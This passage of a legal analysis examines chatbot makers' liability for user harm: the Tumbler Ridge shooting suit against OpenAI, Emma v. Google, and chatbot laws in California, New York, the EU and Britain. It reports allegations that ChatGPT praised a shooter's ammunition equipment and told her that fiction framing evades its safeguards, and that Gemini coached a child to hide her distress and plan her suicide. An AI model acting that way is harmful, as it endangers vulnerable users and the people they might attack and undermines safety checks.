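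The point about licences is correct but does not decide whether OpenAI owes a duty. Tobriner based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and supported it with cases about hospitals and about doctors who had failed to warn a patient's family of an infection. The later statute mainly protects therapists by limiting when a victim can sue them. If OpenAI is not a therapist, it cannot claim that protection, and the court has to decide whether its relationship with the user was close enough to create a duty. The free-speech argument is weaker here than in a suit over what ChatGPT wrote, because holding OpenAI liable for its employees' failure to phone the police would not punish it for anything the chatbot wrote.

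OpenAI's old threshold was in one respect stricter than *Tarasoff*, because it required imminent danger, while *Tarasoff* requires only serious danger. O'Leary wrote that experts had since helped to make the criteria more flexible, because a user may not reveal the target, means and timing of an attack, and that OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. In her letter, dated 16 days after the shooting, she wrote that this work took place "several months ago". If OpenAI changed its criteria before the attack, the plaintiffs can ask why it did not apply the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. The timing also matters because federal and California courts restrict the use of precautions taken after the harm to prove negligence, but not precautions taken before it.

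Even if OpenAI had a duty to call, the plaintiffs must show that the call would probably have prevented the shooting. The attack came eight months after the ban, and the public does not know how specific the June 2025 messages were. The RCMP might have visited Van Rootselaar, removed any guns and arranged treatment, or it might have found nothing it could act on. In *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, Weichel (2026) reports that OpenAI has already told the court that the case concerns British Columbia's policing, mental health treatment and firearms regulation, which suggests that the company will blame others for missing the danger.

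OpenAI's first request, in September, was to move the litigation to British Columbia, where most of the witnesses are. The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. The law on damages also explains each side's preferred court. The Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee writes in *British Columbia is suing OpenAI* that the province's Family Compensation Act sharply limits what a family can recover for a child's death, and that no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company owes a duty to warn in these circumstances. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006) that party hosts owe no duty to people whom a drunken guest later injures, but it distinguished hosts from businesses that sell alcohol. OpenAI is more like those businesses than like a party host, since it sells a service and monitors how customers behave.

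The shooter's conversations with ChatGPT may change the case. On 3 December Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep them all sealed and ordered their release on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) also summarises articles in the magazine *Mother Jones*, which reported that ChatGPT called a piece of ammunition equipment the shooter had made "super cute" and told her that describing a shooting as fiction could get round its safeguards. If the logs confirm this, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI helped to create the danger, and would no longer need to show a special relationship. Corley had not ruled on the request for dismissal by 5 December.

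### Should makers have to report users to the police?

Makers already report some users voluntarily. OpenAI said in August 2025 that a small team reviews conversations in which its systems detect a plan to harm others, and that it may tell the police if the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said at the time that it was not referring users who might harm only themselves, to respect their privacy. In her letter of February 2026, O'Leary added that mental health and behavioural experts now help with hard cases. She promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that a week later Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year. Google, which makes Gemini, has long said that it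 may give a government agency information about a user if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious injury. These policies allow staff to report users, but a victim's family could not easily enforce them as promises.

The main argument for a legal duty is that people who plan attacks often tell someone. A 2021 US Secret Service study of 67 foiled school attack plots found that most were discovered because the plotters had talked or written about them. Classmates often reported them. A lonely teenager may now tell a chatbot instead, and if the company stays silent, no one else may find out. But some of the plotters might never have acted, so the study cannot show how many lives the reports saved.

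False reports are a bigger problem for a chatbot company than for a therapist, who knows a few dozen patients well. Killers are much rarer than suicidal users, so even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms among hundreds of millions of people. The "reasonable price" Tobriner accepted was a few unnecessary warnings from professionals who had met the patient. Some of a chatbot company's false reports would send armed police to the homes of novelists, teenagers making bad jokes, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who are terrified by violent thoughts they will never act on. Human review removes many of these errors, but it requires strangers to read private conversations.

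A duty to warn would lead some users to stop confiding in chatbots. Psychiatrists made the same argument about patients in *Tarasoff*. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn of threats increased homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients said less or therapists avoided dangerous patients. States differ in many other ways that affect murder rates, so the figure is uncertain. The effect might be smaller for chatbots, which do not treat anyone's illness. But a user who feared a report might switch to a model running on his own computer, which no company monitors.

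American privacy law is less of an obstacle than OpenAI has suggested. When OpenAI asked Corley to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed, it cited the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' messages. The Canadian Press reports that Corley held OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Even where the Act applies, it lets a company give messages to an American government agency in an emergency that threatens someone's life. A company with users in almost every country also has to decide which police to trust, because some governments would treat a plan to protest as a threat of violence.

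The strongest argument is for a narrow duty that begins once trained staff have read the messages and concluded that the user probably intends to attack someone. By then the company has already intruded on the user's privacy, and a phone call takes little effort. Federal law similarly requires online services to report child sexual abuse images they find, but not to search for them. This duty could lead companies to stop reviewing conversations so that they never learn of a threat. Courts could discourage that by treating the lack of any review as evidence of carelessness when a company knows that some violent people use its chatbot.

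## What duties have legislatures and regulators imposed?

Legislatures have started to impose duties on chatbot makers while courts consider what those makers owe to users and to the people users might attack. California and New York each passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025 and a stricter one for children in 2026. Nine states are suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws. The European Union's new product liability rules apply from 9 December 2026.

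### California's SB 243

California's first statute, *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243; California Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A system can meet this definition even if its maker does not market it as a friend, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The exceptions include customer service bots, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants.

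The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to a user in California. When one company develops the model and another runs the app, the operator is normally the app company.

An operator must not let its chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or crisis text line, and the operator must publish the protocol's details online. The statute could be read as requiring only that a protocol exist, in which case an operator could comply even though its chatbot encouraged a particular user to die. It could also be read as requiring the operator to prevent such messages, in which case each one may be a violation. Under either reading, the operator does not have to tell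 a parent, a doctor or the police that a user is in danger, and the statute does not address users who talk of hurting other people.

If a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, the operator must make clear that it is not. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret, because it rises both when more users are in distress and when a company gets better at detecting distress.

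Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A family can add this claim to claims for negligence and product liability. The statute does not cover the deaths of Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin in 2025, which happened before it took effect.

### Emma v. Google

In an early test of SB 243, the parents of a 13-year-old girl whom the complaint calls Emma sued Google in Santa Clara County, California, in November 2026. According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the family's lawyers, Emma was a straight-A student with no history of mental illness. In December 2025 she began talking to Gemini on a school-issued laptop through AI Mode, a chatbot feature of Google's search engine. The chatbot allegedly appeared in response to an ordinary search, without her looking for it. By March she was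 exchanging thousands of messages a month with it.

The lawyers allege that Gemini persuaded Emma that she had several severe psychological disorders, coached her to hide her distress from her family and helped her plan her suicide and funeral. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) reports that the school's monitoring software, supplied by another company, flagged a document titled "Funeral" on 17 March. The alert went to a counsellor who had left nine months earlier. Emma's mother, who was away, logged into the account and watched her daughter writing a suicide note before Emma's father intervened. Emma survived, so unlike the users in the wrongful death suits, she can testify about how the messages affected her.

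Google can dispute the SB 243 claim on several grounds, including that a search tool is not a companion chatbot. The closest exception covers bots used only for purposes such as "productivity and analysis related to source information", and the alleged conversations went far beyond that. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. chatbot bill may make AI assistants into liabilities* warned that even a "study buddy" on an education website could qualify as a companion chatbot if it supports students emotionally and keeps up a dialogue.

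Emma's residence in North Carolina is a bigger problem for the family. SB 243 lets any injured "person" sue, but its definition of an operator refers to users in California, and California courts presume that the state's statutes do not govern conduct elsewhere. Her lawyers can argue that Google, headquartered in Santa Clara County, made the relevant decisions in California. Mathias Habib's Lebanese family would face the same difficulty if they relied on SB 243.

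Emma's lawyers stress in the complaint that Google's products never issued an alert. SB 243 does not require an alert to anyone but the user, so they would do better to show that Gemini failed to refer her to a crisis line or that Google had no working protocol. They could also rely on the rules for known minors, since Google can hardly deny that a school pupil's account belonged to a child.

SB 243 does not define how to count violations, so the damages could vary widely. If the violation is one failure to maintain a protocol, Emma would recover the greater of her actual damages or $1,000. If a court counted each of, say, 2,000 messages as a violation, the minimum would be $2 million.

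Emma's parents also claim defective design, failure to warn, negligence, fraudulent concealment and infliction of emotional distress. In July a federal judge said she would probably dismiss a different suit over Google's school laptops because of Section 230, as Dinzeo (2026) reported in *Google likely to dodge US design defect lawsuit aimed at ed-tech tools*. The plaintiffs in that suit alleged that the laptops exposed children to harmful content. Emma's case concerns text that Google's own model composed, so the Section 230 defence should be weaker there. No court had ruled on her claims by 6 November.

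### Adam's Law

In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or violence. On 10 September 2026 he signed a compromise, SB 1119, which lawmakers named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported the compromise.

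From July 2027, an operator that lets children use its chatbot must assess the risks to them before each significant release. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from, among other things, encouraging a child to harm himself or others, discouraging him from confiding in an appropriate adult, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, and giving "excessive praise or flattery". GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text, and the list closely follows the allegations in the lawsuits. By default, the chatbot must not carry memories from one conversation into the next, and a child can use it for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, though the memory rule is looser for those aged 16 and 17.

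California requires a chatbot operator that determines there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm to either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. This duty is narrower than the one Lecher (2026) describes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, which is to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. If an operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those records would help families who now depend on whatever they find on a child's phone.

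Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can sue for damages, and a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Independent auditors must check the larger companies by 2029.

The statute appears to delete SB 243's rules for known minors on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements do not apply until 1 July. During this six-month gap, operators must still find out users' ages or treat everyone as a child, and the suicide protocol stays in force.

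A company could also challenge parts of Adam's Law under the First Amendment. A time limit resembles the rules on addictive feeds that Judge Davila declined to block. A rule against flattery or professions of love would be harder to defend if courts decide that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Protecting children is a strong justification for such a rule, but "excessive" praise is a vague standard.

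### The defence that the AI acted on its own

Another California statute, AB 316, has applied since January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by claiming that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) shows that Krell, who wrote the bill, had in mind cases where AI urges people to cause harm, because she mentioned AI that had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide".

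AB 316 prevents OpenAI from avoiding liability simply because ChatGPT, rather than an employee, generated the words. Otherwise a company could benefit from building a system whose behaviour it could not predict. But the plaintiff must still prove negligence or a defect, and the law expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation and foreseeability. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had no reason to expect a particular kind of reply, and a judge would have to distinguish that argument from the similar one that AB 316 forbids.

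The section also leaves parties free to present evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", such as the user or another company. A jury could assign part of the blame to them but presumably not to ChatGPT.

AB 316 is unlikely to decide the main suits. OpenAI's known defences in *Raine* are that ChatGPT did not cause the death and that Adam misused it, and the statute allows both. The statute also may not apply to a death in 2025, because California courts presume that new statutes do not change the legal consequences of earlier conduct.

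### New York's two laws

New York's first law took effect on 5 November 2025, before California's, according to Mondaq's *State companion bot laws*. The law covers AI companions, defined as systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. A system must do all three, so OpenAI has a better chance of keeping ChatGPT outside this definition than outside California's.

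The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect and address users' suicidal thoughts, including by referring them to a crisis service. Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that the law does not explain what makes a protocol for this reasonable. Operators must also tell every user, adult or child, at the start of a conversation and every three hours, that they are not communicating with a human. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so a bereaved family cannot sue under it.

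Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It forbids a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for children and for users whose age the company has not checked. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, these include pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and holding lewd conversations. The second law defines a chatbot much more broadly than the first. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the definition covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", with exemptions for a few limited uses.

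The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. A court could also shut the chatbot down or order the company to destroy data, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

### Why the states accuse OpenAI of deception

Florida's civil suit of June 2026 and the eight that other states filed in October rely mostly on general consumer protection laws. The eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then exploited that trust by reinforcing delusions and helping people plan attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. The states are following an approach that has already worked against social media companies. Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the suits began, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt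 kids and lied to adults*.

In a typical deception claim, the state must prove that a company made a statement likely to mislead ordinary consumers about something that mattered to them. Iowa's consumer fraud statute is more favourable to the state, because an attorney general seeking an injunction or refunds generally does not have to prove that anyone relied on the statement or suffered damage, or that the company meant to deceive.

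A state therefore does not have to prove causation, the issue that makes the private suits difficult. It only has to show that ChatGPT was less safe than OpenAI told the public. GPT-4o's lower test score in longer conversations, which the *Raine* complaint cites, could help prove that a promise of reliable safeguards was misleading. The free-speech defence is also weaker, because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. Section 230 does not cover a company's own statements about its product.

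The states still have to identify particular statements. If OpenAI told users only that it cared about safety, a court might dismiss that as vague sales talk. OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that its safeguards could fail in long conversations, which may make its later statements harder to attack. The states also accuse OpenAI of harming children, which is a claim of unfairness more than of deception. An unfairness claim often requires proof of substantial injury, though the state can show that injury across many users.

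A victory for the states would bring penalties, refunds or changes to ChatGPT. A family seeking compensation for a death would still have to file its own suit, but it could use any documents or findings the states made public.

### The Federal Trade Commission and Congress

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces a similar ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots and children: OpenAI, Character Technologies, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, its subsidiary Instagram, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for harm before and after release, how they make money from engagement, and what they tell parents. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry and did not accuse any company of breaking the law, but it can use the answers to decide whom to investigate.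 Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act.

Two bills in Congress would go much further. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and create a federal claim for defective design and failure to warn. It would settle whether AI systems are products, on which Judge Conway and OpenAI disagree. The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a month later, would ban AI companions for minors. As introduced, it would also make it a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $100,000, to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it encourages suicide or imminent violence. Prosecutors could then convict a company without having to prove that anyone intended a death, a requirement that is the main obstacle under existing law.

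Neither bill appears to have become law. Levy wrote in late October 2026 that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that President Trump had warned the states against doing so.

### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and it expressly includes software, even software used over the internet. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore not help it much in Europe. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Products on the market before that date remain under the old rules, so courts will have to decide whether a new model in an existing chatbot is a new product.

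The directive covers death, physical injury and "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. A user who became psychotic could claim if a doctor diagnosed an established illness, but distress alone would not be enough.

A claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Once the claimant has proved a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure,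 the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut every presumption. Suppose a French court found that a chatbot's tendency to encourage suicidal users was a defect, and one of those users killed herself. The court could presume that the defect caused her death, and the company would have to prove that it did not. An American family in the same position would have to prove that the defect caused the death.

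But the directive's preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. The EU's Court of Justice made the same distinction under the old rules in *VI v Krone* (2021), where a newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Makers will argue that a chatbot's replies are also information, which would raise the same dispute over content and design as in *Garcia*.

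Someone attacked by a user can also claim compensation, because the directive protects anyone injured by a defective product. If a defect and another person's act together cause the harm, the manufacturer must still compensate the victim in full. The victim would have to show that the defect helped cause the attack.

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. One ban covers systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to themselves or others. Another covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. National authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

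Neither ban requires a regulator to prove that the company wanted to hurt anyone, because it is enough that the system has the effect of distorting behaviour. But the word "purposefully" makes the first ban difficult to apply to sycophancy, because OpenAI can deny using a manipulative technique on purpose if flattery was only a by-product of training. The second ban does not contain that word, so it is better suited to a case about a lonely 14-year-old.

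### Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to assess and reduce the risks from illegal content and from content that harms children. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social media and search engines. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that the Act also covers services where users share chatbots or chatbot output with others, and AI tools that search several websites. A chatbot that only talks privately with one user and does not search the web can fall outside the Act. In February 2026, the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

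Even with that extension, a bot's message encouraging suicide may not count as illegal content if nobody at the company intended to encourage suicide. Content is illegal under the Act only if it amounts to an offence, and the English offence of encouraging suicide requires intent. For text from a bot, the relevant state of mind under the Act is that of the person who the service can assume controls the bot.

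The rules protecting children in the UK's Online Safety Act cover any content that encourages or promotes suicide, or gives instructions for it, regardless of intent. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act does not give families a right to damages.

### Who owes the duty, and who can enforce it?

| Law | Who owes the duty | Who can enforce it | What they must prove |
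|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Anyone a violation injures | A violation that caused an injury |
| California, Adam's Law | Operators, with most duties only for those that admit children | Public prosecutors; harmed children | A violation; children must also prove actual harm |
| New York, 2025 law | Operators of AI companions | Attorney general | No reasonable suicide protocol, or no notice |
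| New York, 2026 law | Providers of most chatbots | Attorney general | A banned feature offered to a child or to a user of unchecked age |
| State deception laws | Any business | Attorney general, and often consumers | A misleading statement that mattered to consumers |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, and sometimes importers and others | Injured people and their heirs | Defect, damage and causation, with presumptions |
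| EU AI Act | Companies that supply or use AI systems | National authorities | A banned practice that causes harm or is likely to |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services within the Act | Ofcom | Failure to assess or reduce the risks |

The new American statutes protect suicidal children much more than people whom a user might attack. SB 243 and New York's 2025 law require protocols only for suicide and self-harm. Adam's Law requires measures against encouraging a child to hurt others, but it gives the person attacked no right to sue. It also would not have covered Stein-Erik Soelberg, who was an adult. Suzanne Adams's estate would have had a clearer statutory basis for a claim under the European directive.

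A rule that only a public authority can enforce may still help a private plaintiff. California courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm they suffered. If an operator ignores Adam's Law after July 2027 and a child dies, her parents could use the violation in an ordinary negligence suit. In Europe, a claimant could argue that the AI Act's ban on manipulation is a mandatory safety requirement, and that a court should therefore presume that a product that breaches it is defective. In either case, the company would still have to pay any fine.
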